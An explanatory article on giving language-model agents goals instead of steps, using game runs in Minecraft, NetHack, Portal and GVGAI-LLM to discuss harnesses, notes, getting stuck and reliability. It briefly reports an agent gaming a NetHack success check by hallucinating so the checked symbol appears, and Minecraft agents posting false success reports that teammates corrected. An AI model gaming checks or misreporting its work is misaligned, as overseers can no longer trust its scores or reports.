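# Giving large language models a goal instead of steps: what games show about planning, getting stuck and reliability

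## What it means to give a model a goal instead of steps

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue text, and it can use that skill to answer questions, write code and follow written instructions. In recent years researchers and hobbyists have connected these models to things they can act on, such as web browsers, programmers' terminals and video games. An agent, here, is a language model running in a loop, where it observes an environment, chooses an action and sees the result.

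Under step-level control, a person or an ordinary program specifies or approves each of the agent's actions, or each short group of actions. Under goal-level delegation, the agent receives only the desired outcome and has to work out the subgoals (intermediate results), the steps and their order.

Researchers disagree about whether the strongest models, given only a goal in a complicated environment, can work out how to reach it. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents little more than the goal of killing the game's final monster, and the agents killed it. Other models in other games have spent thousands of steps without making progress. Either kind of result is easy to misread without knowing how much of the plan the model had to find for itself.

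### Four ways to ask for a champion

In the video game Pokémon Red, the player walks a character around a map, catches and trains creatures, beats eight "gym leaders" to earn a badge from each, and finally defeats the reigning champion. Someone who wants a language model to become champion could ask for this at four levels.

1. Each button press. The instructions read "up, up, left, A", or a person approves every press before it happens. The person has the whole plan and the model contributes next to nothing.
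2. A choice among ready-made skills. Programmers have written routines such as "walk to the nearest Pokémon Centre" or "fight this battle", and the model picks which one to run next. The programmers have supplied the way to do each thing, and the model supplies the order.
3. A list of subgoals. Someone writes down "win the badge in Pewter City, get through Mt. Moon, win the badge in Cerulean City", and so on to the end. That person has supplied the outline, and the model has to find the steps between one entry and the next.
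4. The goal alone. The instruction is "become champion". The model has to know or discover that it needs eight badges, decide where to go first, and work out when its team is too weak. It supplies the whole plan.

Real set-ups are less clear-cut than this, because the wording of the task and the size of each action can vary separately. One agent may get only the goal but have a ready-made routine for walking across the map, as the Minecraft agents did, while another may get the same goal and have to choose each step north or south.

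The size of each action a model can choose makes a large difference on its own. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* using NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player descends through more than fifty randomly generated levels, fetches an amulet and climbs back out. They ran 14 language models with single game commands, with a library of 78 skills they had coded (such as exploring a level, fighting at close quarters and picking up armour), and with both. They kept the game settings and observation format the same throughout.

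With skills, the models got 2.9 times as far as with single commands, and a game cost 86% less because one call to the model covered many moves. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and in 3% without. The skills didn't give GPT-5 a better plan for winning, but the researchers' code made many small decisions for it, so the model shouldn't get credit for all of the gain. Even with skills, average progress was only about 2 on a scale where 100 is a won game.

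### What happens in one turn

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. In *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the same basic loop into more parts: perception, memory, thinking and action.

In the Pokémon example, a turn begins when software sends the model an observation, either a screenshot or the game's internal state written out as text. The model reasons in writing about where the character is and what to do next, then gives an action in an agreed format, such as "press up". The software passes the action to the game and reports the result, which may be a new position or an error message. Before the next turn starts, the agent can write a note to a file, for instance that the cave's eastern exit is a dead end.

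The harness is the software that does all this around the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails. The harness determines what the model sees, which actions it can take, what it can store and what standing instructions it works under. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), a competition and benchmark built on Pokémon, compares whole systems along five dimensions: their tools, their memory, the feedback they give, how they represent the state of the game, and any extra training of the model. The paper introduced this scheme because earlier Pokémon runs had used different games and harnesses, so nobody could tell how much of a result was due to the model.

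Parts of a harness often compensate for a weakness in one particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic added resets that cleared the text. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the resets became unnecessary.

### Why an agent that plays for days needs notes

That limit is the context window, the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once. People measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window matters because the model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the harness has to resend the instructions, tool descriptions and past actions every turn. The model has no record of anything the harness leaves out.

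Filling the context window doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the amount of text in the window grows. One cause is that these models relate every token to every other token. A text of n tokens has n² pairs, so a text of 250,000 tokens has about 62 billion.

When the history gets too long, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness prompts the model to summarize the history and then replaces the full version with the summary. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a window of 250,000 tokens fills up after 500 turns. Karten and colleagues mention an early run in which Claude took 35,000 actions to get through a small section of a Pokémon game. At that assumed rate, the run would need roughly 70 compactions, each a summary built partly on earlier summaries.

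Every compaction loses information, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes decisions about what to keep as irreversible for that reason, unless the harness stores the full record elsewhere. In Pokémon Red, for example, a guard blocks a gate until the player brings him a drink. He seems unimportant at first, so a sensible summary might omit him, and the agent would then lack that information when it needs to pass through the gate hours later.

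An agent can keep information through a compaction by writing notes to files outside the context window and reading them back when it needs them. The research group Epoch AI compacts most models' histories at 250,000 tokens in one of its game benchmarks, and the agents can carry specific information across only in their notes. The agents on the Minecraft team were likewise instructed to store whatever they had to keep through a compaction, including work in progress and next steps.

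A model that can keep notes does not always keep useful ones. Anthropic compared two of its models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, largely a transcript of what characters in the game had said, with two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and it was still in the second town. Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories, including a list of lessons from its own failures. The newer model was also better at many other things, so its notes don't explain all of its extra progress. But a record of which walls are solid saves an agent more work than notes on caterpillars, because the agent doesn't have to test those walls again after the next compaction.

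### Why researchers use games

Much of the evidence on giving models goals instead of steps comes from games. David Hershey, who leads Anthropic's public stream of Claude playing Pokémon, explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted somewhere to see how Claude handles very long tasks. In *BALROG*, a benchmark that puts models into six different games, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) criticized existing tests of agents for involving no more than a few dozen rounds of interaction. A full game of NetHack takes between 10,000 and 100,000 rounds.

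The steps in such games also depend on each other. In Minecraft, for example, a player needs iron tools to mine diamonds, so failing at an early stage blocks the later ones. If a task has 13 stages, an agent passes each one nine times in ten, and any failure ends the run, the agent finishes about one run in four (0.9 to the power 13 is 0.25).

Games also hide information, such as what is in the next room of a dungeon or which team the opponent has chosen, so the agent has to act on guesses and revise them. A game usually ends with a clear result, such as whether the dragon was killed, that can be checked in the server's log.

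Researchers can repeat a game cheaply, at least in principle. In the experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, a NetHack game cost $4.35 on average with single commands and 59 cents with skills. NetHack also generates a new dungeon for each game, so a model cannot win by memorizing the map. Researchers do not always run many games, however. BALROG's first NetHack scores, from the *NetHack Learning Environment*, are based on five games per model.

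Games lack some of the difficulties of real work. "Become champion" is a far more precise goal than most people have at work, and it does not change partway through. A character who dies in Minecraft comes back to life, but a deleted database may be lost for good. The game itself blocks most illegal moves, while an agent with access to a company's systems can do many things that nobody wants. Models' training data also includes thousands of pages of guides to popular games. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their model had learned a great deal about Minecraft beforehand, and that their run does not test play in a game the model has never seen.

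### Before 2025

The early systems mostly avoided giving a model the whole goal at once. *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoided it on principle. Earlier agents had learned by trial and error to turn a distant goal directly into key presses and mouse movements, which took huge amounts of training. The new system put three layers between the goal and the controls. One call to a language model broke the goal into subgoals, another turned each subgoal into structured actions such as "explore", "mine" or "craft", and an interface translated those actions into keyboard and mouse operations.

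The system broke each goal into subgoals recursively. A wooden pickaxe, for example, requires three planks, two sticks and a crafting table, so each of these became a subgoal with its own requirements, and the process continued until nothing further was needed. The system then worked through the resulting tree from the bottom up. After each action it reported success or failure to the model, because a model without that information may repeat a failed plan. It also stored successful action lists for reuse.

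The success rate for obtaining a diamond rose by 47.5 percentage points, from a previous best of around 20%. The agent also obtained all 262 items in the game's main world, while earlier agents together had obtained 78. But the model was given much of the plan. The requirements came from crafting recipes and the Minecraft Wiki, and once those requirements are known, ordering the subgoals is mechanical.

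NetHack has no such recipe book for winning, since the player never knows what is behind the next door. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) describes NetPlay, an agent in which GPT-4 chose one predefined skill at a time, with a memory of only 500 tokens for past events. Given the goal of winning the game, NetPlay averaged 285 points over 20 runs. A short list of hand-written rules using similar skills averaged 250, and autoascend, an elaborate program with no language model, averaged more than 11,000.

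The same agent did much better with more specific instructions. One of the researchers' small tests is about as direct a comparison of goals with steps as the early literature has. A boulder blocked the corridor between two rooms, and the agent carried a pickaxe or wands that could remove it. The agent succeeded in one run out of five without a hint, in three when told to remove any boulders in its way, and in all five when the researchers also explained which tools to use and how. Five runs per version is thin evidence, but success on a task with a magic wand also rose from one run in five to all five.

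BALROG, in November 2024, removed the skills and asked models for the next action at every step, showing them the last 16 observations. The leading models did passably on the simpler games, but on NetHack the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 1.5%. The score uses records of human games to estimate how likely a human player is to win after getting that far, so o1-preview made very little progress. Paglieri and colleagues also found that models did not always act on what they knew. GPT-4o correctly described rotten food as very dangerous when asked, but often died from eating it during play. Several generations of models have since replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do in late 2026, but it is still worth checking whether newer models fail to act on what they know.

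### Getting stuck and getting out

An agent is stuck when it spends many steps without making progress, even though it could make progress by doing something else. By this definition, an agent that is slowly training its team is not stuck, and neither is one facing a door that cannot open. NetPlay got stuck when it tried to walk past a friendly character such as a shopkeeper. The game would prompt it to confirm an attack, and the agent would cancel and try to walk the same way again, until the run timed out. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but with a memory of 500 tokens, the agent had little chance of noticing the pattern.

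Recovery means making progress again, without outside help, after an error, a loss or getting stuck. Cupiał and colleagues describe a game in which GPT-5 ended up in a vault where a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The skill library had no skill for dropping gold. After several calls that achieved nothing, the agent switched to single commands, dropped the gold, followed the exit corridor and went back to using skills. It could switch only because the researchers had left single commands available in that version of the experiment.

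An agent is more likely to finish a long task if it can retry the stages it fails. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 13 stages and any failure ends the run, it finishes about 25% of runs. If it can retry each failed stage once, with the same odds, its chance of passing each stage rises to 99% and it finishes about 88% of runs.

### Three questions about success

When an agent wins a game, readers need different evidence to judge whether a model can do this at all, whether it does so reliably, and whether it did what the person who set the goal wanted.

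One complete run, with a record that others can check, is enough to show that success is possible but not how often to expect it, as Faldor and colleagues say of their own single run. If an agent wins a fraction p of its games, the chance of at least one win in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that wins one game in five therefore has an 89% chance of winning at least once in ten attempts, so a report of only its best attempt will usually show a win. *PRO-LONG* (2026), a study of memory in game-playing agents, found that outcomes varied a great deal between independent runs and recommends reporting the best of several attempts where possible. That is a fair way to find out what a system can achieve, but the average is more useful to someone who needs to rely on it.

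Reliability in the full sense is how often an agent succeeds at a given kind of task without unacceptable side effects, and a score does not reveal side effects or shortcuts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a NetHack experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error had to reach a character called the Oracle. Its measured success rate reached 40%, which surprised the researchers. The agent had learned to make its character hallucinate, which made the Oracle's symbol appear beside it, and the automatic check tested only for that symbol.

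## The case that frontier models can now be given the goal alone

The most optimistic position is that a person can now give one of the strongest models a goal and leave the rest to it, including deciding the order of the work and making any tools it needs. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model of that name, OpenAI told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This is weak evidence because it is a sales pitch. Better evidence comes from three games that models finished in the autumn of 2026: Minecraft, NetHack and Portal. In each case the model was given the goal but no plan for reaching it, though the other help it had varied a good deal.

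### Minecraft: four agents and a one-paragraph brief

A new game of Minecraft starts the player empty-handed in a world of cubes. The Ender Dragon lives in another dimension, the End. To get there, the player makes iron tools, builds a portal to a fiery dimension called the Nether, and collects blaze rods and ender pearls from the monsters that drop them. The player combines these into Eyes of Ender, which lead to an underground stronghold and open the portal inside it. In 2022, MineDojo, a research platform built on Minecraft, listed killing the dragon starting from nothing as one of its moonshot goals.

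Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind put four agents running Gemini 4 Argon, each with its own character, into a randomly generated world. Only one paragraph of the agents' instructions concerned the aim of the game. In it, the researchers told the agents that only the dragon's defeat counted, that they could use any means within the rules of normal play, and that "the players decide how to share the work". The paragraph gave no strategy or subgoals.

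The agents also had the general instructions they get in any environment, which were to check the result of each action, build tools when acting by hand was too slow or unreliable, record lessons in a shared memory and report honestly. The researchers left the agents to decide which tools to build and what to record.

Each agent acted by writing a short JavaScript program, such as one that walks to a given spot and mines all the iron within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, a free library for Minecraft bots, ran the program and returned text about the character's position, health and inventory, or about the error that had stopped it. The agent read this and wrote the next program. It never saw the game's graphics or pressed a key. Mineflayer can dig a block, craft an item or attack, and a plugin finds a walkable route between two points, but neither contains any knowledge of what to do or in what order.

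The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Each character had a program running about 40% of the time. For the rest, its agent was reading results, thinking or writing code while the game kept running. The agents could search the web, but none of their programs made a network request, and neither the programs nor the chat mentions a web source. They seem to have relied on the model's existing knowledge.

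### Twenty-seven hours, step by step

The team reached the main subgoals at these times after the first program ran.

| Subgoal | Hours and minutes |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0:06 |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0:14 |
| Flint and steel | 1:04 |
| Portal to the Nether | 1:42 |
| Nether fortress | 2:57 |
| Ender pearls | 3:06 |
| Blaze rods | 4:17 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10:43 |
| Stronghold, with its portal lit | 13:17 |
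| Arrival in the End | 13:33 |
| All ten healing crystals destroyed | 26:34 |
| Dragon killed | 27:14 |

Ten minutes in, the agent playing as janesick used the game's chat to propose a division of labour. Another, auratian, answered within a minute with a different plan, and the agents soon settled into roles. Auratian took charge of the portal, janesick of smelting and toolmaking, and bulicame of mining diamonds, while gyldenia searched the area for supplies such as food and flint.

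In the Nether, three of the agents found a way to collect ender pearls, which are dropped by monsters called Endermen. Endermen teleport towards any player who looks at them, but they are nearly three blocks tall and cannot follow a player under a two-block ceiling. The agents built low shelters and let the Endermen come to them. Five and a half hours into the run, the agents had 15 pearls in a shared chest.

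The team struggled to get the other ingredient, blaze powder (ground-up blaze rods), home. Janesick burned to death carrying twelve units of it, and a flying monster's fireball destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. The team still needed more than six hours to bring blaze powder back.

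Janesick used geometry to find the stronghold. A thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so the paths of two eyes thrown from different places cross at its position. If the first eye leaves point P in direction u and the second leaves point Q in direction v, the paths cross where P + su = Q + tv, which on a flat map gives two equations with two unknowns, s and t. Janesick wrote a program that recorded an eye's position every 50 milliseconds and solved the equations. The answer was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room. Experienced human players use the same method, so the agent probably didn't invent it, but it turned the idea into working code without anyone suggesting it.

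The team nearly lost the eyes on the way. Auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, and in Minecraft a dead player's belongings lie on the ground for a few minutes and then vanish. Bulicame was eight metres away, and Auratian and janesick each told it exactly where the eyes were and when they would vanish. Bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes left.

The fight in the End took half the run, and the dragon killed the characters 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game and wrote down rules, such as approaching only while it perches. About 21 hours in, auratian pointed out that crystals on top of ten tall pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that the characters could reach the crystals without a pickaxe by stacking dirt to climb beside a pillar, then punch the crystal and dig back down.

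The Gemini agents spent more than seven hours in the End before they acted on what any Minecraft guide explains about the crystals, even though the model had almost certainly been trained on several such guides. GPT-4o had a similar but cruder problem in 2024, when it kept eating rotten food that it could correctly describe as dangerous. Unlike GPT-4o, the Gemini agents eventually noticed the problem and came up with a plan that worked. They destroyed all ten crystals in under five hours and killed the dragon about 40 minutes later, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

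### The tools the agents wrote

The agents wrote and ran 2,783 programs before the win, and 22% of them ended in an error. How the agents dealt with recurring errors matters most for this position.

Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in the way Mineflayer crafts items and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix appears in 655 programs, written by all four agents. A more troublesome fault was that when a program ran out of time, parts of its code could keep running and interfere with whatever came next. The agents wrote a counter that makes this leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 programs refer to it, more than half of the total. Another tool ran in the background and kept a character afloat in water, even while its agent was thinking. By the end there were 42 such helper functions.

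The agents also caught some false reports. One of auratian's programs reported a success that had not happened, and auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later. A second after its character burned to death, Janesick announced that it was on its way back with the blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. In a shared project, an undetected false report can waste hours of everyone's work. The four players corrected these two reports themselves, although none of them had been assigned to check claims. The researchers had told a fifth agent, the Observer, to check the players' claims against the record and watch for cheating, and it never played or advised on strategy.

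The whole effort took about 24,000 calls to the model and cost about $520 at Gemini 4 Argon's introductory list price. The server log records the win, and the researchers kept every program and its output, so the basic facts of the run are well documented.

Faldor and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The difficulty was Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill. Mineflayer gave the agents data on blocks hidden behind solid rock and on the dragon's internal state, neither of which human players can see. The server restarted six times. The characters died 605 times, mostly to monsters, an average of one death per character every eleven minutes, and the agents won partly because Minecraft lets players continue after dying.

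### NetHack: an agent that built its own harness

Death in NetHack is permanent. To win, which players call ascending, the player must carry the amulet out of the dungeon, cross a series of elemental planes and offer the amulet at the right god's altar.

Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. The agent played version 3.6.7 as a dwarven Valkyrie, through a text terminal on Hardfought, a public server whose record of the game is also public. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had won before. In the BALROG tests of November 2024, even the best model had made almost no progress in NetHack.

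Kenny, a blogger who has played NetHack on and off for years without winning, had tried to get models to win before. In January 2026 Kenny published *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, about building a new harness by hand. Several models struggled at the game in that harness. Kenny believed at the time that a model could win only if a person carefully built a harness that gave it the perfect interface and exactly the right information.

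In September Kenny wrote no code and did not read Astra's. Astra built the harness itself. It played from the terminal's text with some structure added, could send several actions in one batch with checks against blindly repeating a key, and passed tedious work to helper programs. It kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation. People had been building much the same parts for models by hand, including the skills and the notes. Astra's first attempt this way came close to winning.

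Both the model and the author of the harness changed between the January and September projects, so the two are not a controlled experiment. A stronger model might have done well in the January harness too. The September win establishes only that a person no longer had to write the harness for an agent to win, but that is enough to support this position.

Kenny calls the run "open book", and the material available to the agent included NetHack's source code. Reading the code is "practically a rite of passage" among enthusiasts, according to *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), though it sounds like cheating to people who don't play the game. The code states the rules, such as what a monster's bite does and how often a prayer works, but not what lies behind the next door in the dungeon, so the agent still had to explore and take risks. However, an agent without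 the code might well have failed, and few real tasks come with a complete statement of their rules.

Ryan and colleagues are more critical of the result itself. They work at Antithesis, a software-testing company whose founders set out years ago to write a program that could beat NetHack. They think earlier bots and Astra won narrowly, relying on lucky dungeons and characters suited to beginners. They are right about the character, since a Valkyrie is one of the sturdier choices. Luck is harder to judge from three games. An agent that wins 1% of its games has about a 3% chance of winning at least once in three, so Astra's true win rate is probably above 1%, but it could still be well below half. Selective reporting of wins is less of a worry than usual here because Kenny had already published the January failure.

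Antithesis has more impressive numbers than Astra. Its system finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, and in half of those it needs less than two minutes. But it does so by exploring many possible courses of the same game until one reaches the end, whereas Astra had one life in each dungeon and could not take back a mistake. Most actions in the world happen only once, so someone who wants to delegate work there learns more from Astra's single win than from a search that can retry after dying. Antithesis's method still fits the optimists' case in one way, because people or AI agents describe part of the task and search fills in the rest. Ryan and colleagues say that capable AI agents can use the system to beat the game in 30 seconds.

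### Portal: a model that had time to think

Portal, a puzzle game that Valve released in 2007, instead tests whether a player can see how a space fits together and then move accurately through it. The player solves a series of three-dimensional rooms using a device that opens two connected holes, so that whatever enters one comes out of the other.

An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play all of Portal, and announced on 5 September that it had finished. The run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to the software that controlled the game), according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. It would have cost $571 at list prices, but a $200 subscription covered it. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports that Astra had no walkthrough or scripted help.

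The software around the model showed Astra screenshots and the character's position, and froze the game while Astra was thinking. When Astra sent a sequence of inputs, the game resumed, carried them out and froze again. A video of the run with the pauses cut out lasts about two hours, so the game was frozen for roughly 22 of the 24 hours. On average, the game ran for about two seconds per tool call.

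Pausing removes almost all of the need for quick reactions. Portal has moving platforms and jumps that a human must time as they happen, but Astra could plan each one while the game was paused. The run is therefore poor evidence that a model could control anything that requires fast reactions. It is better evidence about planning, because a pause gives a player time to work out a solution but doesn't provide one. As with the other two games, there are many guides to Portal, so Astra may have remembered solutions instead of deducing them. It still had to recognise each room from screenshots and turn what it knew into exact movements.

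CozyBlaze was surprised that a model managed this so soon, but says that many problems remain and that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

### From using tools to making them

Earlier systems did well when people supplied a large part of the solution. *Ghost in the Minecraft* drew its subgoals from recipes and a wiki. GPT-5 got much further in NetHack with ready-made skills than with single commands. These results suggested that people who wanted a model to finish a long game should write its skills, and perhaps its plan.

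Optimists answer that the lesson was about who could write the skills at the time. An agent still needs a reliable way to cross a cave or craft a bucket without reasoning about every movement. Nothing in the 2026 runs suggests otherwise, and the Gemini agents relied on their helper functions throughout. But a model that can program can write, test and repair those routines itself. On this view, testing a model with single commands alone leaves out its ability to build the tools it needs.

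Voyager, a 2023 agent built on an earlier model, also wrote Mineflayer programs and stored the useful ones in a growing library of skills. But a component called a curriculum set its tasks one after another. Faldor and colleagues note that the long tasks reported for language-model systems of this kind mostly involved making better tools, such as diamond ones, in Minecraft's starting dimension. Their own agents had no curriculum and went on to two further dimensions and the dragon.

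Tools that an agent makes for itself have an advantage over tools made in advance, because the agent has already met the problem. A programmer who prepares a skill library has to guess what will go wrong. Nobody at Google DeepMind had to foresee that leftover code would interfere with new programs, since the agents ran into the fault and wrote the counter. If this carries over to other environments, a person who delegates a task would not have to anticipate every obstacle, which would save more work than not having to write the plan.

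Of the three runs, the Minecraft one supports the argument best, because the researchers logged every program and could count how often the agents reused each tool. In NetHack the agent wrote more of its own tools, but the evidence is one blogger's account of three games. The Portal run provides little evidence about tools, because CozyBlaze supplied the controller and the pausing mechanism, while Astra contributed the plan.

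Even in Minecraft, the agents had a good deal of help from people. Human programmers wrote Mineflayer, and its path-finding plugin solves a problem that would otherwise have taken much of the agents' time. The general instructions also encouraged good working habits. "The goal alone" therefore means that nobody supplied game-specific plans or tools beyond a public library. That seems a fair use of the phrase, since a software engineer starting a new job gets a comparable amount of help, but the phrase suggests less help than the agents had.

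### Easy settings, special interfaces and children

Each run had something that made it easier, but no single concession explains all three wins. Minecraft was on Easy and let the agents return after dying, though it kept running while the model thought. NetHack did not allow a return from death, but the run had a strong character and the game's source code is open. Portal paused while the model thought, but it reached the model mostly as images, while the other two games came as text. Even together, the three runs don't show that a model could win a game with none of these concessions.

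Faldor and colleagues mention two community projects that killed the dragon earlier. In one, on 15 September, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty, but it had 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The other paired a planning model with a second model that selected actions, and played on Peaceful in a fixed world known to suit fast play. So a model has beaten the dragon on a setting harder than Easy, and models have beaten it with tools they wrote themselves, but none of these three projects did both.

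The complaint about interfaces is strongest in Minecraft. An agent that knows the exact contents of the rock around it has an enormous advantage over a human with a torch, and Faldor and colleagues accept that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. Whether this counts against delegation depends on the job. Much office and programming work already reaches an agent as text, files and error messages, so a code interface is normal there. The Minecraft result is weak evidence for robots, or for software that an agent can operate only by looking at it. The Portal run is more relevant to those cases, though its pauses are the obvious weakness.

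Another objection is that children finish Minecraft too. This is true, and they usually do it with fewer deaths than the agents' 605. The agents were also slower than a typical human, even with their special view of the world. The four of them spent about 109 character-hours in total, while the median time for the main story is 45 hours on HowLongToBeat, a website that collects players' completion times. The run therefore doesn't prove superhuman ability.

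A task that a twelve-year-old could do is still a legitimate test of the claim that a model can find its own way from a stated outcome to the result. How easy a task is for a person is a poor guide to how easy it is for a machine, and a child arrives with years of practice at seeing, moving around and noticing when something isn't working. Children also don't routinely finish NetHack.

Prior knowledge is a better objection, because all three games have been public for more than a decade and the models had learned about them in training. But Astra has also done well on games designed to be unfamiliar, scoring 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee success. In a separate test, the model that ascended in NetHack and finished Portal had not won Minecraft after 141 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's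 *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

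## The case that models still cannot be left to play on their own

Language models can write a playable video game from a single prompt, but they are much worse at playing one. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who works on AI for games, discussed this gap in a March 2026 interview. His group had adapted an established game-playing benchmark for language models, and NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him on their performance: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

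Sceptics can accept that a model can win Minecraft or NetHack but point out that the wins came in famous games, that the game often stood still while the model computed its next move, and that nobody counts the attempts people gave up on. They would therefore expect a model left alone with an unfamiliar game to fail.

### A benchmark of 118 small games

Togelius appears to mean the benchmark that Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *GVGAI-LLM*, a paper he co-wrote. The group later revised the paper to add newer models. The benchmark has 118 two-dimensional games, many modelled on arcade titles. Their rules and levels are short pieces of text, so researchers can easily make new ones that no model has seen.

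At each turn, the software shows the model the level as a grid of characters and lists where things are. It also explains the rules in plain English (for example, touching a key picks it up) and lists the permitted actions. The model replies with one action and gets a new grid, with no record of earlier turns. Poor results are harder to excuse because the model doesn't have to discover the goal or the rules.

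Li and colleagues first ran a small model, GPT-4o-mini, twice on each of 540 levels across all 118 games. It won about 10% of its attempts and failed both attempts on 477 levels. They then ran nine models on six games, with 25 attempts per game. Of the six, Aliens is a shooting game, Zelda is an action adventure, and Escape is mostly about finding a way through. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make a level impossible. RealSokoban uses the same rules but has human-designed levels that need more planning. Boulderdash combines a large map, fast enemies and boulders that can trap a careless player.

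These are the win rates, in per cent, for five of the nine models and for olets, a search program that won an international competition on these games. The last column is a simple average of the six.

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
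| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| olets | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |

The nine models made 225 attempts at Boulderdash in total and won none. However, Boulderdash is hard for every kind of program, and olets won only a little over half its games.

Still, the models in this table differ too much for one harsh verdict to fit them all. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of models, had the same average as olets, which searches through possible sequences of moves before picking one, even though the model had no simulation of the game to search.

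The models' mistakes are stronger evidence against letting them play on their own than the averages are. Models confused rows with columns, or treated two distant objects as neighbours because they were on the same line of the grid. Some did nothing when a key or a switch was within reach. The player's character changes symbol when it picks up a key, and although the prompt explained this, Gemini sometimes responded as if the character had vanished. Agents walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row in games they lost, and 14 in games they won.

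The design of the test probably causes some of this. When a move runs into a wall, the grid stays the same, so a model with no record of its last move is likely to choose it again. In a second test, Li and colleagues gave six of the models up to 20,000 tokens of history, which did not clearly help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate on Aliens rose from 16% to 64%, while o3-mini's on Sokoban fell from 52% to 16%, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers left Gemini 3 Flash out of this second test to save money, and they never let a model keep notes or write a program, which the agents that won Minecraft and NetHack did.

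### Why writing a game is easier than playing one

Smith reports in *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games* that Togelius calls coding a "well-behaved game". Togelius and three colleagues give the full argument in a position paper, *What can we learn about AGI from game AI?*, which he announced on the *Computational Intelligence and Games* mailing list in February 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with something like the breadth of human ability.

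According to NYU's summary, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, programming has clear rules, a well-defined goal and immediate feedback, since a programmer can run the code, read the error and try again. Models have also been trained on a huge amount of code. A new video game may have hidden rules, and a mistake may do no harm until an hour later. Training on text doesn't help much with this, because text contains few records of what a player saw and did and what happened next.

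Other kinds of AI don't solve the problem either. "We do not have general game AI," Togelius told Smith. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over millions or billions of simulated plays, produces specialised systems that can fail when the colours on the screen change. Chess and Go programs look ahead by simulating moves, which requires a fast, accurate simulator that most modern video games don't provide.

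The position paper proposes a test that would change this verdict if an AI passed it. The AI would have to learn a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports a version in which the AI would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS app store this way, without training on them first. None of the agents that won in autumn 2026 attempted this, since each played a single famous game. *AI GameStore* (2026) comes closer, with 100 games based on the Steam and app-store charts, but its seven models played episodes too short to show whether a model would learn a game over a weekend.

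Togelius's explanation also suggests that models could get round the problem by writing programs to play the game, if they are good at programming. The Gemini agents did this in Minecraft, which turned much of the game into work that Togelius thinks suits a model, and Astra did something similar in NetHack. A model that could run code in GVGAI-LLM might write its own search program, since it is given the rules. The benchmark's scores therefore measure how well models play one move at a time, which is narrower than their ability to find a way to win.

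This only works where a game accepts commands from a program and returns information the program can read. Many commercial games do neither without extra software, and whoever writes that software supplies part of the solution.

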